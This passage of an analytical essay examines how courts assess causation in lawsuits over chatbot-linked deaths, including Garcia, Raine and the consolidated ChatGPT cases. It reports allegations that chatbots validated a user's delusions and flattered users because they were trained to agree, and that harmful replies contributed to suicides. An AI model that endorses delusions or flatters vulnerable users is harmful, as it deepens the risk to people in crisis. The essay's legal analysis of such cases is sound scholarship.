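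This explains why lawyers for users and their families often emphasise the user's vulnerability. Hagens Berman, a law firm suing over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, whom he killed, says that ChatGPT built a delusional world that Soelberg was "more than ready to believe". The firm argues that a company should expect some users to be ready to believe such things.

### *Garcia* and *Raine*

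Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In May 2025, when the companies sought to have the case dismissed, a federal court in Florida ruled that the app is a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the court's reasoning that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

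That is a but-for claim, but only about whether the design led to the conversations. It doesn't address whether the conversations led to the death. At that stage, a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling was not a finding that the app had caused anything. It may also be hard to separate a chatbot's design from the ideas it expresses. A reply that endorses a delusion expresses an idea, but the chatbot may have produced it because its makers trained it to agree.

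No jury considered the rest of the argument. In January 2026, the companies agreed in principle to settle this case and several others. The filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. A settlement is weak evidence about causation, since companies also settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

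*Raine v. OpenAI* is still pending. Matthew and Maria Raine sued after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that a full reading of Adam's chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts and other risk factors that began several years before he first used it.

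Even if the chats show both of these things, ChatGPT could still have caused his death. If other replies did harm, a hundred referrals to a helpline don't cancel it. The chats can't show what he would have done without ChatGPT, or with a safer version of it, and this limits his parents' case as much as OpenAI's.

The argument about earlier risk factors is relevant because they make it more likely that he would have come to harm anyway. But most teenagers who have suicidal thoughts don't die by suicide, so his history alone doesn't make it probable that he would have died that spring. Vulnerability can even strengthen a plaintiff's case. In the earlier invented example, among users who voiced a false belief, the chatbot's validation raised the risk of harm from 2% to 10% for vulnerable users and from 0.2% to 0.4% for others. The excess fractions are 80% and 50%, so the chatbot is more likely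 to have caused the harm if the user was vulnerable. If validation instead added 0.2 percentage points to everyone's risk, the excess fraction would be 9% for vulnerable users and still 50% for the others. Evidence that a user was already at risk therefore hurts the defence in the first situation and helps it in the second, and nobody has measured which is closer to the truth.

OpenAI also claims, according to TechSpot, that improper or unforeseeable use "caused or contributed to" the harm, because its terms forbid users from asking for advice about suicide. This is mainly an argument about fault. It's hard to call such use unforeseeable given OpenAI's own estimate of how many users discuss suicide, although it published that estimate only after Adam's death.

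In early 2026, a judge in San Francisco grouped *Raine* with about a dozen similar cases in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By December, the group had grown to 33 cases. The San Francisco Focal reports that the two sides still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules of product liability. The families could still claim negligence, but they would have to prove causation for that claim too.

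### Judging the design instead of the death

In a product liability case, whether a design is defective is a separate question from whether the defect harmed the plaintiff. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) lists warnings, default settings, safeguards, foreseeable misuse and alternative designs as the factors courts consider when they judge a design. None of these depends on what would have happened to a particular user. Under one of California's tests, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, taking into account whether a safer design was feasible.

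Suppose a flattering chatbot produces 120 cases per 100,000 users, while a franker version that costs the same and is just as useful produces 100. The relative risk is 1.2, so under a strict doubling rule all 120 users or their families would lose their claims for compensation. But the design would still be defective, because replacing it would prevent 20 cases per 100,000 users at no cost. The rule also gives companies a strange incentive, because a company whose product raises the risk by 90% would owe nothing, while one whose product raises it by 110% would have to compensate everyone who came to harm.

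Governments can sue over a chatbot's design without representing a particular victim. The Florida Attorney General is suing OpenAI in the public interest under the state's consumer protection law. Eight more states filed suits in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these suits to the states' recently settled claims against Meta. Such laws generally let states seek penalties or product changes without proving how much the product contributed to a particular person's death. A randomized comparison of two designs is better evidence in these cases than any transcript.
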